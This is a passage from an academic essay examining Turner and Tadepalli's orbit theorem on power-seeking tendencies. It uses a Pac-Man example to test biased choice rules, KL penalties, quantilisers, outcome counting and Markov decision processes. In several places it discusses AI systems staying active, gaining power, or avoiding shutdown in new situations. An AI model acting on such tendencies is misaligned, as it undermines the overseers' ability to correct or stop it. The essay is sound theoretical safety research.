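Keeping a default can be a weaker bias. Suppose Pac-Man takes the ghost unless some other option is better by more than m. If m is below 5, he behaves like a maximiser on this orbit and takes the ghost at two vectors. If m is at least 5 but below 10, he also takes the ghost when its utility is 5, for a total of four vectors. If m is 10 or more, he always takes the ghost.

A fixed prohibition also picks out options by name. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, mentions a "vegetarian choice function", which rejects every dish on a menu that contains meat. Bradley points out that the remaining dishes needn't be equally good, so the diner needs a further rule to choose between them. If we forbid Pac-Man both fruits, he always ends with the ghost. If we forbid only the cherry and let him maximise over the rest, he takes the ghost at three vectors and the apple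 at three. The factor drops from 2 to 1 because the permitted part of B contains only one copy of A. If we forbid the ghost, he takes a fruit at every vector.

### How strong a bias must be

We can measure a bias by multiplying the ghost's Boltzmann weight by a number w and leaving the fruits' weights alone. If the ghost, cherry and apple have utilities g, c and a, the rule favours the ghost when

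w × e^(g/T) > e^(c/T) + e^(a/T).

On the orbit of (10, 5, 0), the value that w must exceed depends only on the ghost's utility and the temperature.

| Ghost's utility | Value w must exceed, T = 1 | Value w must exceed, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 22,175 | 10.1 |

Each row covers two of the six vectors. At T = 1, the rule favours the ghost at two vectors when w is between 0.007 and about 148, at four when w is between about 148 and about 22,175, and at all six when w is higher. At T = 5, a factor of about 3 is enough to reverse the majority.

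The numbers at T = 1 are so large because multiplying a weight by w has the same effect as adding T × ln w to the utility. A factor of 148 adds only about 5, which is the difference between the ghost's middle utility and the best fruit's utility of 10. The weight needed to offset a given difference in utility grows exponentially with the difference divided by T.

However, the theorem covers every orbit, and any w above 1 makes it fail on some of them. With w = 1.01 and T = 1, consider the orbit of (10, 10, 0). When the ghost and one fruit both have utility 10, the ghost's weight is 1.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22,247, and the fruits' weights add up to e¹⁰ + 1 ≈ 22,027. The ghost is therefore more likely than the fruits together at two of the three vectors. But no fixed w makes the ghost more likely at most vectors of every orbit. On the orbit of (100, 50, 0), for example, w would have to be about e⁵⁰, or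 5 × 10²¹, for the ghost to be more likely at more than two of the six vectors. So even with a very large w, the tendency the theorem describes may still hold for choosers with strong preferences.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Weights of this kind arise when someone maximises reward but pays a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, which is a given set of choice probabilities. Write ρ(x) for the reference probability of option x, and π(x) for the probability we want to find. The chooser maximises

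J(π) = the sum of π(x) × (x · u) − β × the sum of π(x) × log(π(x)/ρ(x)),

with both sums over the menu. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ. It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies this objective for a finite menu of actions whose rewards the chooser has to learn.

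*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best π with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. If we add λ × (the sum of π(x) − 1) to J and set the derivative with respect to π(x) to 0, we get

x · u − β × (log(π(x)/ρ(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = ρ(x) × e^(x·u/β) × e^((λ−β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every option, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

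π(x) = ρ(x) × e^(x·u/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × e^(y·u/β) over the menu.

*EXACT* (2026) adds that J is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The solution is a Boltzmann rule with temperature β in which each option's weight is multiplied by its reference probability. If ρ is uniform, the reference probabilities cancel and the rule becomes ordinary Boltzmann choice, which the theorem covers.

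If the reference policy takes the ghost with probability a and divides the rest equally between the fruits, the ghost's relative weight is w = 2a/(1 − a). With β = 1, the rule favours the ghost at four vectors in the orbit of (10, 5, 0) only if the reference policy takes the ghost more than 98.7% of the time, and at all six only if it does so more than 99.991% of the time. With β = 5, the thresholds are about 61% and 83%. If the reference policy gives an option probability 0, no finite reward can make the rule choose it.

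As β shrinks, the reference policy matters less. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that, for a single decision, puts the chooser's expected utility minus the penalty at most β × log(1/ρ_min) below the best expected utility. Here ρ_min is the smallest reference probability. If ρ_min is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2.3 when β = 1 and at most 0.23 when β = 0.1.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and finds that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. These researchers use the objective to train models on human preferences or on answers that a program can check, and the reference policy is commonly the model's behaviour before this training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms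 only approximate the objective, so the formula describes the ideal solution and not necessarily a trained model.

### Quantilising from an uneven base

Quantilising with a uniform base is EU-determined, and Turner and Tadepalli prove the orbit majority only for that case. Suppose instead that the base probabilities are 0.8 for the ghost and 0.1 for each fruit, and that q = 0.5. The chooser keeps the best half of the base probability and draws from it.

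- If the ghost has utility 10, it fills the whole top half, and its probability is 1.
- If the ghost has utility 5, the better fruit takes 0.1 of the 0.5 and the ghost takes the other 0.4, so the ghost's probability is 0.8.
- If the ghost has utility 0, the two fruits take 0.2 and the ghost takes 0.3, so the ghost's probability is 0.6.

The quantiliser favours the ghost at all six vectors. Larger utilities would make no difference, because the final probability of any set is at most its base probability divided by q, which for the fruits is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the same base probabilities serve as the reference policy for a chooser with a KL penalty and β = 1, then w = 8 and the chooser favours the ghost at only two vectors. Large enough rewards can overcome the bias under a KL penalty, unlike the quantiliser's.

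The quantiliser's protection depends on q. The quantiliser favours the ghost at four vectors if q is between 0.2 and 0.4, but at only two if q is below 0.2, as a maximiser does.

Escaping the result also depends on keeping the base fixed while we rearrange the utilities. Suppose we rearrange the two together, so that the outcome with utility 10 always has base probability 0.8. With q = 0.5, the chooser always takes that outcome, which is the ghost in two arrangements and a fruit in four. The factor of 2 returns, because relabelling options, utilities and base together leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same holds for a reference policy.

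### Limiting the utilities

An ordinary maximiser can escape the result if some rearrangements of his utilities can't occur, as when the ghost's utility is always 10. A weaker restriction can be enough. Suppose we know only that the ghost's utility is never below the apple's. Then three vectors in the orbit of (10, 5, 0) remain: (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (5, 10, 0). The maximiser chooses the ghost at the first two and the cherry at the third, so the majority has reversed. Exchanging ghost and cherry at (10, 0, 5) would give (0, 10, 5), which the restriction rules out.

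The theorem still applies if a limit on utilities treats all outcomes alike, because rearranging a utility vector that meets the limit gives another that meets it. For example, the limit could require all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, or exactly one of them to be positive.

What a chooser cares about can also limit which utility vectors occur. Suppose he always values cherry and apple equally. Then (10, 5, 5) is allowed, but the other two members of its orbit, (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), are not. He takes the ghost at (10, 5, 5), so the ghost is his choice at the only allowed vector in this orbit.

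*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a related result for utilities drawn at random, under a similar condition. The distribution must be *permutation-invariant*, meaning that rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely they are. A set of lotteries and its relabelled copy are then equally likely to contain the better option, and adding lotteries to the copy can't lower its chance. A distribution that always gives the ghost a utility of 10 violates the condition.

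Limiting the utilities needn't remove the tendency, though. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), as reported in *The Veto Variable* (2026), argue that an agent whose goals must be compatible with its training is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As a simple example of a limit, suppose we add a fourth outcome, hitting a wall, and fix its utility at 0, while the ghost, cherry and apple have utilities 10, 5 and 1 in any order. A maximiser choosing among the four sure outcomes still takes a fruit in four of the six allowed arrangements, because the limit still allows the exchanges that the proof uses.

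A choice rule can also escape the result by combining a limit on utilities with a fixed bias. No fixed bias was enough for every orbit when utilities could differ by any amount. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, the ghost's reward is at most 1 below the best fruit's. With β = 1, the regularized policy then favours the ghost at every allowed reward vector if the reference policy takes it more than 73.1% of the time (e/(1 + e)).

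### Is there no way round within expected utility?

Turner has claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency. This follows from theorem A.13 when the scheme is EU-determined, every utility vector can occur, and the sets and menu meet the theorem's conditions.

The claim is false if "based on expected utility" has its ordinary meaning. A quantiliser ranks options by expected utility, and a chooser with a KL penalty maximises expected utility minus that penalty. Both can favour the ghost throughout an orbit because they also use probabilities attached to particular options. The claim also fails for plain maximisers under some restrictions on which utilities can occur. The theorem rules out an escape that uses only expected utilities.

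Turner also suggests that procedures that are harder to redirect, such as imitation, may be safer. In his work with Tadepalli, the larger set B stands for the outcomes that an AI system can reach only by staying active or gaining power, so a bias towards A could make the system less likely to seek power. But a rule can be hard to redirect without having that bias. A rule that always takes the cherry ignores u as completely as one that always takes the ghost, but it favours B at every vector. A also isn't always the safe set, since in the Pac-Man example it means death. The suggestion is sound only where the designer knows which outcomes are safe and can build in a strong enough bias towards them.

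### What an escape costs

A rule that we can't redirect is less useful to someone who wants different things at different times. Suppose each of the six vectors in the orbit of (10, 5, 0) describes our utilities equally often, and we pass the current one to the rule as u. Any rule that ignores u then gives us an average utility of 5, the same as a random pick, because each outcome's utility averages 5 across the six vectors.

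Rules that take some account of u can do better, but only up to a point. If a rule is at least as likely to choose the ghost as a fruit at every vector, it chooses the ghost at least half the time. It then gets at most 10 when the ghost has utility 10, 7.5 when it has 5, and 5 when it has 0. That averages at most 7.5, compared with 10 for a maximiser. The table gives the results for several rules on the three sure options, where "80/10/10" means probabilities of 0.8 for the ghost and 0.1 for each fruit.

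| Rule | Vectors favouring the ghost | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 2 | 10 |
| KL penalty, reference 80/10/10, β = 1 | 2 | 9.9 |
| Maximising with the cherry forbidden | 3 | 8.3 |
| Keeping the ghost unless the gain exceeds 7 | 4 | 8.3 |
| KL penalty, reference 80/10/10, β = 5 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Quantilising, base 80/10/10, q = 0.5 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Imitating a demonstrator, 80/10/10 | 6 | 5 |
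| Always taking the ghost | 6 | 5 |

Turner and Tadepalli argue similarly that a good learning algorithm should be able to train an agent for many different tasks, so they expect good algorithms to be easy to redirect. However, an algorithm can be easy to redirect without being good, since a minimiser is as easy to redirect as a maximiser but gets an average of 0.

Another drawback of imitation is that the demonstrator's ability limits the imitator's. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source, and imitators that do surpass people usually do so by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. It proposes training a model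 to predict people instead. Such a model could do work that no person in its data could have done, but nothing beyond what some conceivable human could do.

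## How should options and outcomes be counted?

In the Pac-Man example, a maximiser with three different utilities ends with the ghost in a third of the arrangements. That share depends on listing one ghost and two fruits, and it changes if we list the outcomes of the same game differently. Suppose we list death by the red ghost and death by the pink ghost as separate outcomes, each available as a sure option. Four different utilities can be arranged in 24 ways, and each outcome has the highest utility in six of them, so the maximiser dies in 12 of the 24, or half. If we list all four of the arcade game's ghosts separately, he dies in two-thirds of the arrangements.

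Theorem A.13 holds under each of these descriptions, but its conclusion changes. With one ghost, the set of fruits contains two copies of the set of deaths, so the fruits have a majority with factor 2. With two ghosts, each set contains one copy of the other, so every EU-determined rule must favour the deaths at exactly as many vectors as it favours the fruits. With four ghosts, the set of deaths contains two copies of the set of fruits, so the deaths have a majority with factor 2. If we instead kept one ghost and divided the apple into a hundred apples, the fruits would have a majority with factor 101.

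Dividing outcomes into versions makes a difference only if some outcomes are divided into more versions than others. Ten ghosts against twenty fruits still gives a third and a factor of 2.

Dividing an outcome also changes which choosers we count. Someone who doesn't care which ghost kills him gives both deaths the same utility. If we list the outcomes as red ghost, pink ghost, cherry, apple, his six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 are (10, 10, 5, 0), (10, 10, 0, 5), (5, 5, 10, 0), (5, 5, 0, 10), (0, 0, 10, 5) and (0, 0, 5, 10). He still dies in two of the six. But these vectors no longer form one orbit and instead lie in three orbits of 12 vectors each. All the other vectors in those orbits belong to choosers who prefer one ghost to the other. So the share who die rises from a third to a half only because we have included choosers with preferences between ghosts.

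We can't easily tell from the maze whether to include them. Economists and mathematicians have had the same difficulty when counting the options on a menu, predicting choices between similar options, and listing the possible states of the world.

### Ranking menus by freedom of choice

Suppose that x is better than y. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) give six rankings of the menus {x}, {y} and {x, y}, with a reasonable interpretation for each. Someone who makes the final choice himself and cares only about what he ends up with is indifferent between {x, y} and {x}, because he would take x from either. Someone who ranks menus only by the freedom they offer puts {x, y} first and treats {x} and {y} as equal.

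Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that this second attitude leads to simply counting options. They considered transitive rankings of finite menus that satisfy three conditions:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves any choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If z is on neither A nor B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with z added offers at least as much as B with z added.

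The only such ranking puts one menu above another exactly when it has more options. To prove this, we first show that menus of equal size rank equally. For menus with one option, this is the first condition. Suppose it holds for menus with n options, and let A and B each have n + 1. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves menus with n options, which rank equally. By the third condition, they still rank equally when we put the shared option back. If A and B share no options, replacing one option in A with one from B gives a menu that shares options with both. This menu ranks equally with A and with B, so by transitivity A and B rank equally.

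Adding an option x to a menu D always increases freedom. For any y in D, {x, y} offers more freedom than {y} by the second condition. Adding the rest of D to both menus, one option at a time, preserves this ranking by the third condition. So if A has more options than B, then A offers more freedom than a subset of A that is the same size as B. That subset ranks equally with B, so A offers more freedom than B.

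The usual objection concerns options that are nearly identical. A traveller who can only take a train and one who can only take a blue car have no choice, so they rank equally. If we also offer each of them a red car, the third condition requires that they still rank equally, even though the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second can only choose a colour. We could instead count *kinds* of transport, which gives two for the first traveller and one for the second. But this violates the third condition. It also violates the second, because a red car and a blue car together would offer no more freedom than one of them. We would also have to decide what makes two options the same kind.

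### The red bus and the blue bus

Similar options are also a problem for theories that predict how often people choose each option. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a fixed positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options on the menu. Boltzmann choice is a rule of this kind, with weights that depend on expected utility.

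The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in a 1960 review. In his example, a music lover chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5. She does the same when the alternative is a recording of the same symphony under a different conductor, and she is indifferent between the two conductors. Luce's rule then requires weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so she chooses the Debussy with probability 3/7 when all three recordings are on offer. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore makes her more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, even though she prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven recording.

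Textbooks now usually illustrate this with buses. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, but Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third.

Every EU-determined rule assigns equal probability to options with equal expected utility. So if the car and the two buses all have the same expected utility, the car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whether the commuter maximises, minimises or follows any other EU-determined rule.

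The rules give different results when the car is better than the buses. In the next table, the two buses have the same expected utility. In the Boltzmann row, the weights of the car and each bus are in the ratio 3:2, as in Debreu's example.

| Rule | Car, with one bus | Car, with two buses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 1 | 1 |
| Minimising | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann | 0.6 | 0.429 |
| Best of 2 draws | 0.75 | 0.556 |
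| Satisficing, all good enough | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Quantilising, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |

A different EU-determined rule only partly solves this problem. Suppose the commuter gives Boltzmann weight to each *level* of expected utility and then divides a level's share equally among its options. The two buses now count as one option, and the car keeps its 0.6. But if the new option is a bicycle that is exactly as good as the red bus, the rule treats the bicycle as a second bus. And if the blue bus is very slightly better than the red one, the two buses occupy different levels and the car's probability falls to about 0.429 again. The rule uses only expected utilities, so it cannot distinguish a duplicate from a different option that is equally good.

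The difficulty disappears if we don't list the buses separately. If the outcomes are only "by car" and "by bus", both buses are the option (0, 1). A menu is a set of options, so it contains this option once, and the car has probability 1/2. If the red bus and the blue bus are separate outcomes, the menu has three options and the car has probability 1/3. So the number of options on a menu can depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

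### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

The same problem arises for *states of nature*, the ways the world might be regardless of what we choose. Suppose we know the utility of each option in each state but have no idea how likely the states are. An option is then a row of utilities, one for each state, instead of a list of probabilities.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum that appeared in print in 1954, compared four rules for such decisions:

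- Laplace's rule treats all states as equally likely and takes the option with the highest average utility.
- Maximin takes the option whose worst result is best.
- Hurwicz's rule gives weight α to an option's best result and 1 − α to its worst, for some fixed α between 0 and 1, and takes the option with the highest total.
- Minimax regret compares each entry with the best that any option offers in the same state. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule takes the option whose largest regret is smallest.

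Sinn (1980) credits the second of these to Wald, the third to Hurwicz, and minimax regret to Niehans and Savage.

In an example of Milnor's with four options and four states, each rule makes a different choice. The Hurwicz column uses α = 1/2.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Hurwicz | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
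| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Laplace's rule selects P, maximin selects Q, Hurwicz's rule selects R for any α above 1/4, and minimax regret selects S. The best results in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1, so S has a regret of 1 in every state, whereas Q has a regret of 3 in state 2.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives a formula that covers three of the four rules. We arrange an option's utilities from worst to best, multiply them by fixed weights that sum to 1, and add the results. With four states, the weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) give Laplace's rule, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives maximin, and (1 − α, 0, 0, α) gives Hurwicz's rule. Minimax regret doesn't fit because an option's regret depends on which other options are available.

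### Milnor's axioms

Milnor listed conditions that a ranking of options might satisfy and worked out which combinations single out each rule. All four rules satisfy three basic ones. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is *symmetric*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the names of the options or the states. And an option that is better than another in every state ranks above it. The remaining conditions distinguish the rules:

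- New options: adding an option to the menu doesn't change how the old ones rank.
- Weak form of the same condition: this need hold only if the added option is not better than all the old ones in any state.
- Bonus: adding the same amount to every option's utility in one state doesn't change the ranking.
- Duplication: adding a state in which every option has the same utility as in an existing state doesn't change the ranking.
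- Mixing: if two options rank equally, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.
- Rescaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds all along a sequence of tables does not reverse in the limit.

In the next table, each column's rule is the only one that satisfies the three basic conditions and those marked "axiom" in that column. For Hurwicz's rule, the conditions allow the whole family, with one rule for each α.

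| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New options | axiom | axiom | axiom | violates |
| New options, weak form | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | axiom |
| Bonus | axiom | violates | violates | axiom |
| Duplication | violates | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| Mixing | satisfies | axiom | violates | axiom |
| Rescaling | satisfies | satisfies | axiom | satisfies |
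| Continuity | satisfies | axiom | axiom | axiom |

The entries marked "violates" for Hurwicz's rule hold for α strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the rule is the same as maximin. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorems for Laplace's rule, maximin and Hurwicz's rule.

Small examples show two of the violations. In Milnor's table, minimax regret ranks S above P. Removing R lowers the best result in state 2 from 4 to 3. The largest regret is then 1 for both S and P, so they tie, although neither has changed. The second example concerns mixing. Hurwicz's rule with α = 3/4 gives the rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) a value of 3/4 each, but a coin toss between them gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has a value of only 3/8.

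Laplace's rule has the shortest list of axioms, and we can derive it in a few steps. If two rows differ only by a swap of two entries, then exchanging the names of the two states and of the two options gives back the original table, so by symmetry neither option can rank above the other. The new-options condition extends this result to larger menus, and repeated swaps extend it to any reordering of a row. We can therefore reorder each row separately without changing the ranking.

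The entries of Q and R both add up to 4. In ascending order, the two rows are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 4). The bonus condition lets us subtract 1 from both in the last state, which leaves (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). We then put each row back in ascending order and subtract 1 from both in the last state. After two more rounds, both rows are (0, 0, 0, 0). No step changes how the two options compare, so Q and R rank equally. The same procedure works for any two rows with equal totals. If one row has a lower total, we raise all its entries by the same amount until the totals match. The raised row ranks equally with the other row, and it ranks above the original because it is better in every state. So the ranking follows the totals, and therefore the averages.

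### Why duplicated states exclude Laplace's rule

Suppose state 2 in Milnor's table is "it rains", and we replace it with two states, "it rains and the coin in my pocket shows heads" and "it rains and the coin shows tails". Each option has the same utility in both as it had in state 2. With five states, the averages are 1.4 for P, 1 for Q, 1.6 for R and 1.4 for S, so Laplace's rule now selects R instead of P. The worst results, best results and regrets stay the same, so the choices under the other three rules don't change.

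Maskin thinks the duplication condition best captures complete ignorance. Someone who treats the two rainy states together as twice as likely as one of the dry ones is claiming to know something about the weather. In this setting we have no reason to call the original states equally likely, so a defender of Laplace's rule can't justify answering that they were equally likely before the split and aren't afterwards.

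If duplicating a state never changes how options rank, symmetry and transitivity can force two options to rank equally even when one is better in one state and never worse. With two states, (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank equally by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which must still rank equally. But (1, 2, 2) also ranks equally with (2, 2, 1), because they differ only by an exchange of two states. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) ranks equally with (2, 2, 1), although the second is better in the middle state and the same in the other two.

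Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses this argument to defend Laplace's rule against the charge of arbitrariness. He finds it compelling that an option should rank above another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. This principle, symmetry, transitivity and the new-options condition are together incompatible with duplication. So if the objection defeats Laplace's rule, it also defeats every other rule that satisfies these four conditions.

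Milnor's own theorems avoid the contradiction because his basic condition is weaker, applying only when an option is better in *every* state. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all rank (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equally in Gustafsson's three-option example. That is hard to defend, since the second option is one unit better in one state and no worse in the others. Modifying maximin to first remove every option that is worse than another in this way would violate the new-options condition, because (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally acceptable on their own, but adding (2, 2, 1) eliminates only the first. Gustafsson's argument shows that Laplace's rule is no worse than its rivals in this respect, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show how to divide the states.

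The same reasoning explains why rules unaffected by duplication depend only on the worst and best results. If m is the worst result and M the best, then (m, M, M) must rank equally with (m, m, M). Any row (m, x, M) with x between m and M falls between these two, so it ranks equally with both, and the value of x does not matter. Arrow and Hurwicz proved a general result of this kind. Maximin requires one further step, which shows that M does not matter either. The rows (m, m, M) and (m, M, m) rank equally, and a coin toss between them replaces the second and third entries with the midpoint of m and M. By the mixing condition, the toss is at least as good as either row, although its best result is lower. Repeating this step brings the best result as close to m as we like, so by continuity the best result does not affect the ranking.

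We can avoid dividing states by representing each option only by the set of results it might have, an approach described in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information* (Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester, 2012). Its supporters argue that states can be partitioned in different arbitrary ways, whereas the set of results stays the same. But this discards information we may need. As sets of utilities, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) are both {1, 2}, so the approach cannot rank the second higher. If we then assign equal probabilities to the results in each set, as a variant of Laplace's rule does, we also have to decide when two results are the same.

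### Two uses of symmetry

Milnor uses symmetry as an axiom. It excludes any ranking that depends on the names of states, and together with a few other axioms it leaves only one rule or one family of rules. Turner and Tadepalli instead start with a rule that already has joint invariance and count the utility vectors at which it favours each set. Their result assumes so little else about the rule that it covers minimising, which violates even Milnor's condition that an option better in every state should rank higher.

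The orbit count still has the same weakness as Laplace's average. Laplace's rule weights all states equally, so the average changes when a state is split in two. Splitting an outcome likewise changes the orbit count, which gives equal weight to each rearrangement of utilities. A share of an orbit is not yet a probability, so it means something different from Laplace's average, but both depend on first deciding what counts as one state or one outcome.

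Symmetry also requires that we can exchange the items. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that doesn't know whether a recession or a boom is coming. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a recession, and 10, 20 and 25 in a boom. One option pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 in a recession and 10 in a boom. Maximin chooses the second. But a rule that ignores the recession and applies maximin to the boom alone chooses the first, and it satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Symmetry can't exclude this rule, because no payoff from a boom can occur in a recession, so we can't exchange the two states. If the payoff ranges overlap, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms, provided we add one more independence condition. Similarly, the orbit result fails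 if the ghost's utility is always 10, because the exchanges the proof needs are then impossible.

### What could fix the division?

One reply is that the physical system or program we are modelling already has a list of outcomes. A computer game, for example, has a definite set of states. If outcomes are complete states of the program, anyone can check how many are deaths and how many are survivals, so we can't choose a division to get the answer we want.

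However, a program's states record much more than whether Pac-Man is alive. They may include his position, the score and where each ghost is, so each way of dying corresponds to many outcomes. Most utility vectors over these outcomes describe very odd preferences, such as valuing dying with one score far more than dying with the next. A model whose outcomes are whole histories of play would give different counts. For a system outside a computer, we also have to choose how much physical detail to include. So this reply makes the count objective only once we have chosen a model, and that choice still needs a justification.

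The larger the imbalance, the more splitting it takes to remove the majority. With one ghost and two fruits, a single split is enough. In the earlier example with 2 final states after death and 51 after survival, we would have to divide the deaths into 51 outcomes, and leave the survivals undivided, to bring the maximiser's share down to a half. A tendency that rests on a large imbalance can therefore hold despite much disagreement about how to list the outcomes. But nothing rules out an extremely uneven division, so we can't show that a majority holds under every division.

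Gustafsson considers a criterion based on preferences instead of physics. Two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and two states count as different exactly when some *possible* option has different outcomes in them. The option need not be available, because otherwise the list of states would change with the available options. He expects the number of states to become enormous, since for almost any way of splitting a state in two, we can imagine an option, such as a bet on a coin toss, that has different outcomes in the two parts.

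This criterion is even more awkward for the orbit count, because Theorem A.13 allows every utility vector, including those of people who like being eaten by ghosts. If all these tastes are rationally permissible, so is preferring to be eaten by the red ghost rather than the pink one, and the criterion never merges any two outcomes. To merge the two deaths, we would have to exclude the utility vectors that rank one above the other, and perhaps others as well, even though the theorem allows them all.

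A different reply leaves the list alone and builds similarity into the choice rule. In the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, similar options share a combined weight. If their separate weights are v₁ and v₂, the combined weight is

(v₁^(1/s) + v₂^(1/s))^s

where s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different the options are. With weights of 3 for the car and 2 for each bus, the buses have a combined weight of 2 × 2^s. If s = 1, this is 4 and the car has probability 3/7, as under Luce's rule. If s = 1/2, it is about 2.83 and the car has probability 0.515. As s approaches 0, the combined weight approaches 2 and the car's probability returns to 3/5. This solves Debreu's problem, but only after someone has told the rule which options are alike and chosen s.

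A rule could measure how similar two options are from the probabilities alone, by comparing how they distribute probability over the outcomes. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are very similar, because 90% of their probability falls on the same outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes in the same way in both options leaves this overlap unchanged, so such a rule can still be jointly invariant. But a sure red bus and a sure blue bus have no overlap, and neither do a sure bus and a sure car. To treat the two buses as similar, the rule needs information about the outcomes themselves.

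When a rule depends on which outcomes are similar, we can use only relabellings that preserve those similarities. Suppose a rule treats deaths by the red ghost and the pink ghost as alike but the cherry and the apple as different. No relabelling that turns the deaths into fruits preserves these similarities, so the argument for an orbit majority doesn't apply. If the rule treats the two fruits as alike too, we can exchange both deaths with both fruits. Each set then contains one copy of the other, and the rule favours them equally often in every orbit.

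## Does the result hold for agents that act over time or are trained?

In the Pac-Man example, the player makes a single choice. A real player makes many moves, and a program that has learned the game may not compare expected utilities. If the player plans ahead, we can treat each plan as one option in a menu and apply the theorem to that menu. For a trained program, we also need to know whether changing the rewards in training changes the program's eventual behavior.

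### From moves to a menu

A common model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* says which action to take in each state. The policy and the starting state determine how likely each final state is, so every policy corresponds to a lottery over final states. The menu contains every lottery that some policy can produce.

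Suppose going left in the maze leads to the ghost, and going right leads to a junction from which Pac-Man can reach the cherry or the apple. He has only two first moves, but the menu still contains three sure options, two of which require going right. A maximiser with three different utilities therefore goes right in four of the six arrangements. In general, a move that keeps more final states within reach leads to a larger set of options. Death is the extreme case, since a dead player can't reach any other state.

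Rewards may also arrive at every step. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now. Adding up these weights over all visits to each state gives the policy's *visit distribution*. Its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives probabilities, which form a lottery over states. The policy's total discounted reward is proportional to the expected utility of this lottery, with the rewards as utilities. Turner and Tadepalli include visit distributions among the lotteries their theorem can cover.

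However, discounting can make the larger set less attractive. Suppose only the three final states give rewards, and Pac-Man reaches the ghost one step sooner than he could reach a fruit. A fruit's reward then counts γ times as much as the ghost's. With γ = 0.4, a fruit worth 10 counts as 4, so he prefers a ghost worth 5. On the orbit of (10, 5, 0), he takes the ghost at four vectors instead of two. The two fruits are no longer copies of the ghost, because they come later.

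### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by drawing a reward function R from a distribution D and asking how well an agent that starts in state s could do. If V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can get from s, then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of (V*(s, γ) − R(s)).

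The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

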